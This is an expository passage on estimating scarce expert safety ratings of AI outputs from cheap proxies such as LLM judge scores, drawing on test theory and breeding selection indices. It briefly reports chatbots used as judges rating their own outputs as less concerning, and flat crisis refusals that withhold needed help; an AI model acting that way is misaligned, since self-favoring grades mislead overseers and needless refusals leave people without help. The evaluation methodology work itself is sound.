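# Predicting scarce expert safety labels from cheap correlated measurements

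## Scarce expert safety labels and the cheap measurements that correlate with them

An expert safety label is a qualified person's rating of how safe or harmful one output of an AI system is. For example, a psychiatrist may grade a chatbot's reply to someone who mentions suicide, or a chemist may grade how much a model's instructions would help an amateur make a chemical weapon. AI companies, government institutes and academic researchers use these labels to decide whether a model is fit for release and to compare models. Experts are slow and expensive, so most outputs never get a label, but nearly every output can get a cheaper measurement, such as a score from a second language model. If that measurement (a proxy) correlates with the expert label, it provides some information about the missing label. Other fields have long dealt with the same problem. Breeders predict traits that are expensive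 to record from cheaper ones, and survey statisticians estimate averages by combining a few careful measurements with many rough ones.

### Who the experts are and what they cost

Tests for weapons-related risk need people with rare backgrounds. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, measured whether a pre-release model helped non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks better than a search engine did. They had 46 technical experts (12 chemical, 12 biological, 11 radiological, 11 nuclear) and 32 operational experts rate the plans of 527 participants. These were 67 different people, because most of the radiological specialists were also the nuclear specialists. Technical experts needed a finished or nearly finished PhD in the field, specific weapons expertise, or decades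 of technical work at a nuclear reactor. Operational experts had studied terrorism or organised crime at a similar level, or had typically worked on it for at least ten years in the military, intelligence or the police. Two experts of each kind rated every plan. A fifth or sixth joined when scores differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 points on a likelihood from 0 to 100%. Gupta and colleagues list the cost of this process as a limitation of their method.

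Medical labels can be much cheaper per item. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, recruited 27 doctors, checked their licence numbers against the professional registers, and paid them $65 a session. A doctor typically rated 16 short exchanges in a 22-minute session, so each rating cost about $4. They collected 488 human ratings, while their judge, a language model working from a written scoring guide, produced 82,277 scores for single exchanges. Other specialists cost far more. *Metric Match* (2026) puts labelling by oncologists at up to $500 an hour, for tasks that sometimes take several hours.

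Expert panels are often tiny. For *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a benchmark on suicide risk, one psychiatrist labelled all 516 posts, and two colleagues from the same department checked the reliability of the labels without pay. The same psychiatrist also wrote the severity scale and the clinical prompt for the models, so the whole benchmark reflects one person's view. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a much larger network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, more than 170 of whom took part in the work. Its psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses, which is a lot for expert review but a tiny fraction of what ChatGPT writes in a day.

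Outsiders can weigh such labels only if they know who gave them and how. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks. If people grade open-ended answers, the developer should at least state the graders' qualifications and affiliations, describe the grading instructions, and say whether the grading was blind and whether agreement was high. For full credit, the developer should also report how many graders there were, how it recruited them, how many graded each item independently, how it settled disagreements, and a suitable agreement statistic. If a model does the grading, the developer should name it, describe any modifications, give the rubric and an example prompt, and report whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts or another automatic grader. The standard covers only reporting,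 so a poor test can satisfy it if the report gives readers enough information to see that the test is poor.

### The usual proxies

The most common proxy is a judge score. The judge may be a general language model with a rubric in its prompt, or a safety classifier such as Llama Guard, trained on human labels to separate safe text from unsafe. Lay raters cost more than models but much less than doctors. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, a label cost $0.083 from an online worker and $0.001 from a language model.

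Refusal detection is even cruder, since a program just searches for phrases that models use to decline requests. It costs almost nothing, but for some harms it counts the less safe response as the safer one. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) note in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that a flat refusal in a crisis may deprive a person of essential help. Multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge score a whole model rather than individual outputs, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that these scores may correlate poorly with performance on open-ended tests.

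A proxy must also vary, because a measurement that comes out the same for nearly every plan cannot help identify the dangerous ones. Gupta and colleagues searched the participants' conversations with the model for technical and instructional keywords, and in each of the four domains, 96 to 98% of the model-assisted plans had at least one conversation that matched. Expert review, however, found material uplift only in the radiological domain. The search was meant only to establish whether the model gave practical instructions at all.

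In a hypothetical case, a company has 10,000 answers that its chatbot gave to people in a mental-health crisis. A judge has scored all of them (the pool), and clinicians have rated 200 (the labelled sample). At the price Weilnhammer and colleagues paid, one rating for every answer would cost about $41,000 and take about 230 hours of doctors' time. A large company could afford that once, but it would have to pay again for every new version of the chatbot, and pay several times as much if one rating per answer proved too noisy to rely on.

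### True value plus error

Suppose a clinician gives one of the 200 invented answers a harm rating of 6 out of 10. A colleague might have given it 4, and the same clinician might give it 7 next week. Classical test theory, the part of psychology that deals with such scores, splits every measurement in two:

*y* = *u* + *e*

The recorded score is *y*. The true value *u* is the average over a great many hypothetical ratings of the same answer under the same rules, and the error *e* is whatever pushed this particular rating away from that average. If the error has nothing to do with the true value, the variances add up, and reliability is the share that comes from true differences:

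reliability = variance of *u* / (variance of *u* + variance of *e*)

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this to LLM judges. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance reflects real differences in quality and 30% is measurement error.

Reliability depends on the answers as much as on the rater. With an error variance of 1 and a true variance of 4, reliability is 0.8. If the same clinicians rate a chatbot whose answers have a true variance of 0.25, reliability falls to 0.2, even though the clinicians' error variance is unchanged. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% and changed only how widely the scored responses differed. A standard reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu therefore rejects the interpretation in *Diagnosing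 the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* that a low value shows a model is unfit to be a judge, and the simulation supports this objection.

The proxy has its own true value, *u*, and its own error, *e*. For a judge, *u* is the score it would give on average over many runs, whether or not that score is right. If the judge always overrates answers that end with a hotline number, that bias is part of *u*, and rerunning the judge won't reveal it because reruns reveal only *e*. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small, older-generation OpenAI models the same comparisons 50 times, using pairs of answers close in quality. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the model's own majority. Newer judges can be far steadier. When Weilnhammer and colleagues reworded their scoring guide, the scores for whole conversations agreed at 0.96, where 1 is perfect.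 A steady judge may still measure the wrong thing, so the true correlation also matters. This is the correlation between the proxy's *u* and the expert label's *u*.

Noise hides part of that correlation. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the standard correction more than a century ago (Spearman (1904), in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things*). The argument is short. Errors that are independent of each other and of the true values add nothing to the covariance of two measurements, but they do add to the variance of each. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

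observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of label × reliability of proxy)

In the invented case, one clinician's rating has a reliability of 0.5, the judge has a reliability of 0.8, and the true correlation between them is 0.95. The company would observe a correlation of only 0.95 × √(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.60 and might discard an excellent judge.

The formula also implies that even a flawless proxy cannot correlate with a label above the square root of the label's reliability. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, different doctors' ratings of the same exchange correlated at 0.41, which puts the ceiling for one doctor's rating near 0.64. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports an estimated reliability of 0.093 for workers' ratings, averaged by occupation, in an occupational test of AI. That caps the correlation at about 0.30 if the theory's assumptions hold. Averaging more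 raters increases reliability. The mean of *k* ratings, each of reliability *r*, has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so using four doctors instead of one would raise it from 0.41 to about 0.74. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root in Spearman's formula estimates the true correlation, but Schumacker relays a warning in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that this correction does not make the measures better predictors.

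Everything so far assumes independent errors, and critics attacked that assumption early. Spearman (1910), in *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data*, reports their complaint that the discrepancies between successive measurements are often not accidental, because practice or fatigue changes what the later one measures. With safety labels the danger is shared error, which moves the proxy and the expert label together although the target trait, the true safety of the output, has not changed. If a clinician and a judge both read a transcript that has lost the line about the pills, both will rate the answer too kindly. A clinician who sees the judge's score first may drift towards it, which is why Weilnhammer and colleagues hid those scores from their doctors. A hurried clinician who leans on warm tone and tidy layout, as the judge does, has the same effect on the observed correlation. When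 errors correlate, the formula gains a second term:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*₁*r*₂) + error correlation × √((1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂))

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two reliabilities. If they stay at 0.5 and 0.8 but the true correlation falls to 0.70 and the errors correlate at 0.5, the two terms are 0.44 and 0.16, and the company again observes a correlation of 0.60. With only one rating and one score per answer, the company cannot tell this mediocre judge from the excellent one.

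### Single outputs, failure rates and rankings

How much a flaw in the proxy matters depends on the use, and flaws matter most when predicting the label of a single output. The invented company may want to know which of the 9,800 unrated answers were dangerous, and errors on different answers do not cancel out. This use requires high accuracy, meaning a high correlation between the prediction and the true value. How much a proxy improves accuracy depends jointly on its reliability and true correlation. Weilnhammer and colleagues intend their scores for auditing and comparing chatbots, and expressly not for predicting the risk to an individual user.

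An average failure rate can be accurate despite large errors on single answers if those errors cancel, but errors that mostly go in one direction bias it. In Zhu's experiment with real model verdicts, the judge's checklist totals correlated at 0.92 with the correct ones, yet they ran 0.46 of a point too high on a ten-point scale, because the judge accepted 10.4% of the missing items and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Correlation does not detect such a bias, but a labelled sample can reveal it. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) therefore keeps the human ratings as the quantity to estimate and treats the judge's scores as auxiliary data. As long as the investigator controls the probability with which each item goes to human review, a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Kim contrasts this with active learning, where people label items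 to train a model that will predict labels for future items.

A judge's bias can change a ranking of models only if it differs between models. Weilnhammer and colleagues used four of the chatbots under test as judges and found that judges rated their own model's outputs as less concerning than other judges did. A company that used its chatbot to score itself would therefore get scores that are too favorable, even if they tracked safety well from one answer to the next. Averages can also be more reliable than the individual ratings behind them. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* estimated a reliability of 0.065 for ratings of single tasks and 0.731 for whole families of occupations, so ratings that are nearly useless for one task may still rank broad groups fairly well.

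### The parallel with breeding, and where it stops

Breeders use the same model. Runcie and Cheng (2019), in *Pitfalls and Remedies for Cross Validation with Multi-trait Genomic Prediction Methods*, write it as *Y* = *U* + *E*, where *Y* is the recorded traits, *U* the true genetic values and *E* the non-genetic deviations. The breeder has records of a secondary trait that is easy to measure and wants to know the genetic value of a focal trait that is hard to measure. The secondary trait's usefulness depends on how repeatable both traits are, how strongly they correlate and why, and what each costs to record.

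| In breeding | In safety rating |
|---|---|
| Focal trait, such as grain yield | Expert label |
| Secondary trait, such as early plant height | Proxy |
| Genetic value | True safety of the output |
| Heritability | Reliability |
| Genetic correlation | True correlation |
| Non-genetic correlation, such as a wet corner of the field that changes both traits | Shared error |

The algebra carries over unchanged. The evidence does not, since breeders have tested their methods on crops and livestock and not on AI outputs.

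Heritability is also a narrower notion than reliability. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* traces the term to the 1930s, when breeders used it to predict how traits such as milk yield would respond to selective breeding. It defines heritability in the narrow sense as the share of a trait's variance that comes from additive genetic variation. Better feed makes a cow give more milk, but the breeder counts that effect as error because the calves will not inherit it. Heritability can therefore be low even when the trait is measured perfectly. With AI outputs, by contrast, every real difference in safety belongs to *u*, and only rating noise belongs to *e*. Heritability otherwise behaves like reliability. It holds for one population only, and measurement error lowers it, as *Which mouse multiparental population is right for your study?* points out.

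The larger difference is in *u* itself. Breeders who disagree about milk yield can weigh the milk, but clinicians who disagree about a chatbot's answer have no comparable measurement to settle the question. Genetics has a similar problem when the trait is a diagnosis, and *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* lists differences between diagnosing clinicians as a source of poor reliability. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts with a common rubric. Agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect, and was lowest on suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that the psychiatrists disagreed because they held different, coherent clinical outlooks, such as putting safety first or putting keeping the person engaged first. Adding raters would average out *e*, but it would not produce a single *u*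 when raters hold different outlooks.

Clinicians sometimes agree more closely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions and reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. The two studies use different statistics and different material, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that much depends on the rubric. Results also depend on whose labels are used as the reference. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two clinicians labelled the answers, and the more experienced one's labels served as the reference. By those labels, the judge missed 2 of 13 violations of one rule (15.4%); by the other clinician's, it missed 1 of 18 (5.6%). These counts are too small to establish a difference in the miss rate, but switching clinicians raised the number of violations from 13 to 18 for the same answers.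 The invented company would have to settle its rubric and its panel before measuring any correlation, because a close correlation with the 200 ratings would show that the judge matches those clinicians' idea of safety.

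## How much accuracy a correlated measurement can add

Once the invented company has settled its rubric and panel, it has a clinician's harm rating and a judge score for each of the 200 answers in its labelled sample. Both are imperfect measurements of the answer's true harm *u*, the average rating over a great many clinicians. A plain average of the two wastes information if one is noisier than the other or measures something slightly different. Since the 1930s, breeders have used a better method called an index, a weighted sum with weights chosen to best predict the target trait.

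### Where the weights come from

Plant breeders used to select plants in the field by visible characters, such as ear size as a sign of yield, usually without knowing how much weight to give each one. Smith (1936) proposed calculating the weights with a discriminant function, a weighted sum that the statistician Ronald Fisher had described that year. Hazel (1943), in *The Genetic Basis for Constructing Selection Indexes*, extended the method to choosing parents, where the hidden quantity is the breeding value, half of which an animal's offspring express. Kempthorne and Nordskog (1959), in *Restricted Selection Indices*, point out that Smith's argument involves essentially no genetic theory. It requires only a hidden true value and some measurements that contain error, so it also applies to chatbot answers.

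The derivation is short. Express the rating *y*₁ and the judge score *y*₂ as deviations from their averages. The index is

*I* = *b*₁*y*₁ + *b*₂*y*₂

and the average squared error of the prediction, (*u* − *I*)², works out as

var(*u*) − 2(*b*₁*c*₁ + *b*₂*c*₂) + *b*₁²*P*₁₁ + 2*b*₁*b*₂*P*₁₂ + *b*₂²*P*₂₂

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the covariances of the two measurements with *u*, *P*₁₁ and *P*₂₂ are the variances of the measurements, and *P*₁₂ is the covariance between them. The terms in *c* reward weight on a measurement that moves with the true value, and the terms in *P* penalise noise and overlap. The error is smallest where its derivative with respect to each weight is zero:

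*P*₁₁*b*₁ + *P*₁₂*b*₂ = *c*₁

*P*₁₂*b*₁ + *P*₂₂*b*₂ = *c*₂

In matrix form this is *Pb* = *c*, so the best weights are *b* = *P*⁻¹*c* for any number of measurements. *Prediction of Breeding Values and Aggregate Genotype* (von Rohr, 2024) gives the equivalent result for a breeder who wants to improve several traits at once. With a single measurement, the weight is its covariance with the target divided by its variance, which is the slope of an ordinary regression line. With several, multiplying by the inverse of *P* keeps the index from counting the same information twice.

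Nobody observes *u*, so the company has to infer *c*. For the rating, *c*₁ is the reliability times the variance of the ratings. To estimate the reliability, the company needs some answers rated by at least two clinicians. The judge's covariance with the true values is easier to infer, because it equals the judge's covariance with the ratings if the judge's errors are independent of the clinicians' errors. In that case, an ordinary regression of ratings on judge scores in the labelled sample gives the right weight for the 9,800 answers that have only a judge score, and the company doesn't need to know the reliability of either measurement. If the errors are shared, the weight is wrong because it partly reflects the shared error instead of safety.

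*Genetic change of multiple traits* (van der Werf, 2005) proves that, at the best weights, the covariance between the index and the target equals the variance of the index. The accuracy is therefore the standard deviation of the index divided by that of the true values, so predictions vary less than the true values when accuracy is below 1.

A company might prefer a simpler rule, with a separate cut-off for each measurement. Breeders have compared this approach with an index for improving several traits at once. According to a review by Lin (1978), theory shows that an index is at least as efficient as separate cut-offs. Experiments on fruit flies, alfalfa, mice and oats confirmed this, although another fruit-fly experiment did not.

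### One rating and one judge score

Breeders write reliability as *h*², so *h* is its square root. Let *h*₁² be the reliability of the expert label, *h*₂² that of the proxy, *r* the true correlation between them and *p* their observed correlation. If every variable has a variance of 1, the covariances with the target are *h*₁ for the label and *r*·*h*₂ for the proxy. These are also the accuracies of each measurement alone. Putting them into the weight formula gives the accuracy *R* of both together:

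*R*² = (*h*₁² + *r*²*h*₂² − 2·*h*₁·*r*·*h*₂·*p*) / (1 − *p*²)

Suppose now that one clinician's rating has a reliability of 0.4, close to the correlation of 0.41 that Weilnhammer and colleagues found between doctors. The judge has a reliability of 0.9, and the true correlation is 0.7. The rating alone has an accuracy of √0.4 ≈ 0.63, and the judge alone 0.7 × √0.9 ≈ 0.66. With independent errors, the observed correlation is 0.7 × √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.42, so

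*R*² = (0.4 + 0.441 − 2 × 0.42 × 0.42) / (1 − 0.42²) ≈ 0.593

and the accuracy of both together is 0.77. The weights are 0.43 for the rating and 0.48 for the judge score, in standard deviations. If a clinician rates an answer two standard deviations more harmful than average and the judge scores it as average, the index puts its true harm only 0.86 standard deviations above the average.

In this example the judge predicts the consensus of many clinicians slightly better than one clinician does, although it measures something different. Breeders make the same comparison when they decide whether to select on the trait they want to improve or on a correlated one. According to van der Werf, selecting on the correlated trait is more efficient if *r*·*h*₂ exceeds *h*₁. Here the judge would match one clinician if the true correlation were about 0.67. Combining the judge score with one clinician's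 rating would give an accuracy of 0.77, slightly higher than the 0.76 from averaging two clinicians' ratings.

These accuracies leave large errors on single answers. A prediction with accuracy *R* leaves a fraction 1 − *R*² of the true variance unexplained. If true harm has a standard deviation of 2 points on the ten-point scale, the typical error of a prediction is 1.55 points from one rating, 1.50 from the judge and 1.28 from both. Limited accuracy matters less when choosing among many items, because the expected gain from selection rises in proportion to accuracy. In Van der Werf's small simulated example of ten bulls with a heritability of 0.4, one record per bull also has an accuracy of 0.63. The five bulls ranked highest on that record had an average true breeding value of 11 kg, compared with 17 kg for the five truly best.

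The accuracy of 0.77 applies only to the 200 answers with both measurements. The rest of the pool has only judge scores, which give an accuracy of 0.66, and these predictions vary less than true harm does. Suppose true harm is roughly normal with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the company calls anything above 7 dangerous. About 223 of the 9,800 unrated answers would be dangerous, but only about 13 would have a prediction above 7. The predictions can still rank the answers for review, but counting the predictions above 7 would badly understate the failure rate.

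### When the errors correlate

An error correlation changes the observed correlation *p* and leaves the accuracy of each measurement alone as it was. In the invented case it has this effect:

| Correlation between the errors | Observed correlation between rating and judge score | Accuracy of the best index |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| +0.5 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The judge that agrees most closely with the clinicians adds the least. If a garbled line in a transcript makes the clinician rate the harm too high and the judge score it too low, the two errors partly cancel in the weighted sum, while the true harm remains because it raises both measurements. If the line misleads both in the same direction, the errors do not cancel. The causes of shared error in the previous section push both measurements the same way, so a company has more reason to expect the result in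 the bottom row than the one in the top row.

The figure of 0.74 also depends on the company knowing about the shared error. If it assumed the errors were independent, it would infer a true correlation of 0.90 from the observed correlation of 0.54. It would then give the judge too much weight and expect an accuracy of 0.88 from the index, but get 0.72. For the unrated answers, it would expect 0.86 from the judge alone and get 0.66.

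Even a measurement unrelated to safety can help if it predicts the expert's error. Rendel (1954), in *The Use of Regressions to Increase Heritability*, explored this idea for breeding, using a second character as an index of environmental changes, with tibia length and body weight in mice as examples. Suppose the company logs how long each clinician has been at work, and tired clinicians rate more harshly, so that hours worked correlate at 0.5 with the rating error and not at all with true harm. Hours worked then correlate at 0.39 with the ratings. The formula reduces to *R*² = 0.4 / (1 − 0.39²), and accuracy rises from 0.63 to 0.69. The weight on hours worked is negative because the index subtracts the harshness that tiredness predicts.

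More ordinary measurements can also get negative weights. Breeders often use records on an animal's full siblings, which share some of its genes but may also share its surroundings. In van der Werf's example, shared surroundings account for 15% of the variance. The siblings' average gets zero weight at a heritability of 0.7 and a negative weight above that, because it then mainly corrects for the surroundings.

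### When a second measurement pays

A second measurement adds nothing if *r*·*h*₂ = *p*·*h*₁. In words, the judge's score would have to rise as much with one point of clinician error as with one point of true harm. The judge would then give no clue about which part of an unusual rating was real. Sales and Hill (1976), in *Effect of sampling errors on efficiency of selection indices*, express the condition as the equality of two regressions, one between the true values and one between the recorded values. (Their summary has the first trait regressed on the second, but the weight formula requires the regression of the second on the first.)

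Thompson and Meyer (1986) calculated how much a second trait raises the accuracy for a target trait under two patterns of correlation, and van der Werf reproduces their results. The calculation assumes one record of each trait on the animal itself and nothing from its relatives. These are the percentage gains over using the target trait's own record alone:

| True correlation / error correlation | Heritability of second trait | Gain if target's heritability is 0.1 | Gain if it is 0.3 | Gain if it is 0.5 |
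|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 / +0.5 | 0.1 | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| +0.5 / +0.5 | 0.3 | 9% | 0% | 1% |
| +0.5 / +0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 2% | 0% |
| +0.5 / −0.5 | 0.1 | 40% | 18% | 10% |
| +0.5 / −0.5 | 0.3 | 59% | 23% | 11% |
| +0.5 / −0.5 | 0.5 | 70% | 25% | 12% |

A second trait therefore adds the most accuracy when the target trait has low heritability, the second trait has high heritability, and the true and error correlations have opposite signs. It adds none when the two correlations are equal and the two heritabilities are equal. In the upper half of the table, where the second trait is the noisier one, the small gains of 1 to 3% come from giving it a negative weight, so that it corrects for error. These gains have not been tested on AI outputs, but they follow from the two-measurement formula, so they would hold for a clinician and a judge with the same reliabilities and correlations. The correlations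 for real judges have to be measured, because the formula does not determine them.

A correlated measurement adds less when other information about the target is available. When van der Werf adds records on parents and siblings for both traits, the largest gain in the table falls from 70% to 25%, and the 25% gain in the upper half falls to 8%. Using similar items in the way van der Werf uses relatives requires separate models, but extra raters also reduce the gain, and their effect is easy to calculate. If the errors are independent, the quantity *R*²/(1 − *R*²) adds up across sources. In the invented case, one clinician contributes 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67 and the judge 0.441/0.559 ≈ 0.79. The sum is 1.46, which corresponds to the accuracy of 0.77. The average of four clinicians' ratings contributes 2.67, so adding the judge raises accuracy only from 0.85 to 0.88. If a single rating had a reliability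 of 0.9, accuracy would be about 0.95 with or without the judge. At a reliability of 0.1, adding the judge would raise accuracy from 0.32 to 0.69, where the judge alone would give 0.66.

A noisy proxy adds little accuracy, even when the label is also noisy. Van der Werf works through an example in cattle where weaning weight has a heritability of 0.4, the same as the clinicians' reliability. The second trait, feed intake, has a heritability of 0.25, a true correlation of 0.5 with weight and an observed correlation of 0.2. Adding feed intake to the index raises the expected gain in weight from 6.80 to 6.93 kg per round of selection, or 2%, whereas the judge improves accuracy by 22% in the invented case. Feed intake gets a positive coefficient in the index because animals that eat more tend to be heavier, even though the breeder in this example doesn't care how much they eat.

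### Ceilings and repeated proxies

The accuracy of a proxy alone is *r*·*h*₂, so even a perfectly reliable proxy cannot exceed *r*. The company can bring its judge close to that limit by running it many times on each answer and averaging the scores. In the invented case, this would raise the judge's accuracy from 0.66 to at most 0.70, and the accuracy of judge and clinician together from 0.77 to 0.79. Raising the true correlation from 0.7 to 0.9, perhaps with a better scoring guide, would help far more, bringing the judge alone to 0.85 and the pair to 0.88.

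A second judge model may add little more than another run of the first would. If two judges each have an accuracy of 0.66, measure exactly the same thing and differ only in random error, their scores correlate at 0.90, and adding the second to the index raises the index's accuracy from 0.77 to 0.78. If the second judge's departures from the clinicians' consensus are instead unrelated to the first's, their scores correlate at only 0.44, and adding the second raises the index's accuracy from 0.77 to 0.83. For any number of judges that each have accuracy *a* and correlate with one another at *q*, the accuracy of their average cannot exceed *a*/√*q*. With an accuracy of 0.66 and a correlation of 0.90, that limit is 0.70, however many judges the company pays for. Whether a panel of judges is worth its cost therefore depends on how strongly real judges share their errors, which has to be measured.

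The same limit applies when breeders predict an animal's breeding value from its siblings' records. According to van der Werf, the records of 1,000 half-siblings give an accuracy of about 0.5, and those of 1,000 full siblings about 0.7. However many siblings are measured, their records carry no information about the genes the animal does not share with them. The records of 1,000 offspring give an accuracy of 0.98 or more, because each offspring carries a separate sample of the animal's own genes.

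Two rather weak proxies can predict well together if they complement each other. Blasco, in *Quantitative Genetics, Prediction and Selection Theory*, gives an example with feed conversion, the amount of feed an animal needs per kilogram of growth. The index predicts feed conversion without measuring it, using growth rate and back fat thickness, whose true correlations with it are −0.7 and 0.4. With Blasco's heritabilities, growth rate alone would predict feed conversion with an accuracy of 0.38 (once its sign is reversed), and back fat alone with 0.28. Together they reach 0.53, whereas a direct record of feed conversion, with a heritability of 0.2, would reach only 0.45. The combination works so well because fast growth goes with better feed conversion and thick fat with worse, yet the two have a small positive observed correlation, so each helps to correct the other.

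### Weights from a small labelled sample

All these accuracies assume that the company knows the reliabilities and correlations, but it has to estimate them. Sales and Hill analysed how errors in such estimates affect a breeder who adds a second trait to an index. Estimated weights usually exaggerate the benefit, and when the second trait is in fact useless, the predicted benefit equals the real loss from including it. The loss from poor estimates is roughly a quarter of the squared coefficient of variation (the standard error divided by the estimate) of the target trait's estimated heritability. As a rough guide for the company, if two clinicians rate each of the 200 answers, the standard error of a reliability of 0.4 is about 0.06 and the loss about 0.6%. With only 20 answers rated twice, the loss would be about 6%. Both losses are small beside the 22% that the judge adds, but either could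 wipe out the gain from a redundant second judge.

Van der Werf also reproduces figures from Sales and Hill on how many records a breeder needs before a two-trait index can be expected to beat a one-trait index. With a target heritability of 0.2, a second trait with a heritability of 0.5, and families of four half-siblings, 208 records are enough if the second trait truly adds 39%. The breeder needs 1,432 records if it adds 6%, and 17,800 if it adds 0.5%. These numbers depend on the family design, so they do not carry over to clinicians, who would repeat ratings instead. But in either field, exploiting a small improvement will take a large sample.

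Moderate errors in the assumed correlations reduce accuracy only a little, as long as the signs are right. In one of van der Werf's examples, with records on relatives, the true correlation is 0.5 and the error correlation is −0.5. Using the second trait with these values raises accuracy by 25% compared with ignoring it. A breeder who assumes 0.2 and −0.2 still gains 17%, but one who assumes −0.2 and 0.2, which reverses both signs, loses 36%.

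In simulations based on wheat, Runcie and Cheng found that neither of their two-trait methods did worse than a one-trait method when given the true variances and correlations. With estimated values, both two-trait methods did worse when the correlation between the traits' true values and the correlation between their errors were low. This supports leaving out a proxy that is weakly correlated with the label. For stronger proxies, van der Werf gives a good argument in *Multiple Trait Genetic Evaluation* for using rough estimates. Leaving out the second trait amounts to assuming that both correlations are zero, and an inaccurate estimate is often closer to the truth.

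## Methods that predict several correlated traits together

An index combines the measurements of one answer and uses no data from other answers. But if clinicians have rated three answers that give the same bad advice as harmful, a fourth, unscored answer with that advice is probably harmful too. Breeders often make this kind of inference, because a young bull has relatives with records long before it has its own. Their standard tool, the multi-trait mixed model, combines information from other traits with information from similar items.

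### The model, matrix by matrix

Runcie and Cheng set the model out for one focal and one secondary trait. The breeder begins by stacking the records into a single column. For the 200 invented answers with a clinician's rating and a judge score, that column has 400 entries: all the ratings, then all the judge scores. To the earlier split into true value and error, the model adds the trait's average *μ*:

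*y* = *μ* + *u* + *e*

The true values have the covariance matrix *G* ⊗ *K*, and the errors have *R* ⊗ *I*.

*G* has one row and one column per trait. Its diagonal holds the true variance of each trait, and the other entries hold the covariances between the traits' true values, which give the true correlations. *K* has one row and one column per item and holds the similarity between every two items. Breeders calculate it from pedigrees or DNA. For their wheat simulations, Runcie and Cheng used 803 lines from a real breeding programme and a *K* based on 14,217 genetic markers. The symbol ⊗, the Kronecker product, multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other, so that

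covariance of (trait *a* in item *i*) with (trait *b* in item *j*) = *G*ₐᵦ × *K*ᵢⱼ

A clinician's rating of one answer helps predict the judge's score for another answer to the extent that the two traits are correlated and the two answers are similar.

*R* is the counterpart of *G* for errors. Its diagonal holds the error variance of each trait, and its other entries measure the error that traits share. *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the error on one item is assumed to be unrelated to the error on any other. This assumption fails if one harsh clinician rates a whole batch. Breeders face the same problem when one row of a field is wet, and they correct for it beforehand. In *Improving Genomic Prediction Using High-Dimensional Secondary Phenotypes*, Melsen, Kunst and colleagues (2024) corrected for the trial, row and column of each wheat plot.

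*G* and *R* are not known in advance, so restricted maximum likelihood estimates them by choosing the values that make the recorded data most probable. Ordinary maximum likelihood treats the estimated averages as the true ones, which makes its variance estimates too small, just as dividing by *n* instead of *n* − 1 does for a sample variance. The restricted version avoids this by using only differences among the records that do not depend on the averages.

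The data can separate *G* from *R* because errors do not carry over from one answer to another. If high clinician ratings on some answers go with high judge scores on *different* but similar answers, shared error cannot be the reason, so the pattern counts towards *G*. In principle, this lets the company tell an excellent judge from a mediocre one even with a single rating and a single score per answer. However, *K* must contain enough similarity between answers. If no two answers are similar, *K* equals *I*, and the data determine only the sum *G* + *R*.

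With *G* and *R* in hand, the breeder calculates the best linear unbiased predictions, or BLUPs:

*û* = (*G* ⊗ *K*)(*G* ⊗ *K* + *R* ⊗ *I*)⁻¹(*y* − *μ*)

The inverted matrix contains the covariances among all the records, and the matrix before it contains their covariances with the true values. This is the index equation *b* = *P*⁻¹*c* with every record on every item used as a measurement. "Linear" means that the prediction is a weighted sum, "unbiased" that predictions and true values have the same average, and "best" that no other unbiased weighted sum has a smaller average squared error. The prediction is best in this sense only if *G* and *R* are correct.

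### Three answers, one of them unrated

Suppose the invented pool contains answers A, B and C, and a clinician has rated only A and B. C shares most of its wording with A (similarity 0.8) and a little with B (0.2), while A and B share none (0). As before, the clinician's reliability is 0.4, the judge's is 0.9, their true correlation is 0.7 and their errors are independent. If ratings and scores both have a variance of 1, *G* has diagonal entries of 0.4 and 0.9 and off-diagonal entries of 0.7 × √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.42. *R* has diagonal entries of 0.6 and 0.1 and off-diagonal entries of zero.

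The clinician rates A two standard deviations more harmful than average (+2) and B one standard deviation less harmful (−1). Because 60% of the variance in ratings is error, the model shrinks these figures to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4. It then passes them on to C in proportion to similarity: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = 0.56. In matrix form, with *o* for old (training) items and *n* for new ones, this step is

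*û*ₙ = *K*ₙₒ *K*ₒₒ⁻¹ *û*ₒ

The inverse prevents double counting when the training items resemble one another. Here A and B don't, so it has no effect.

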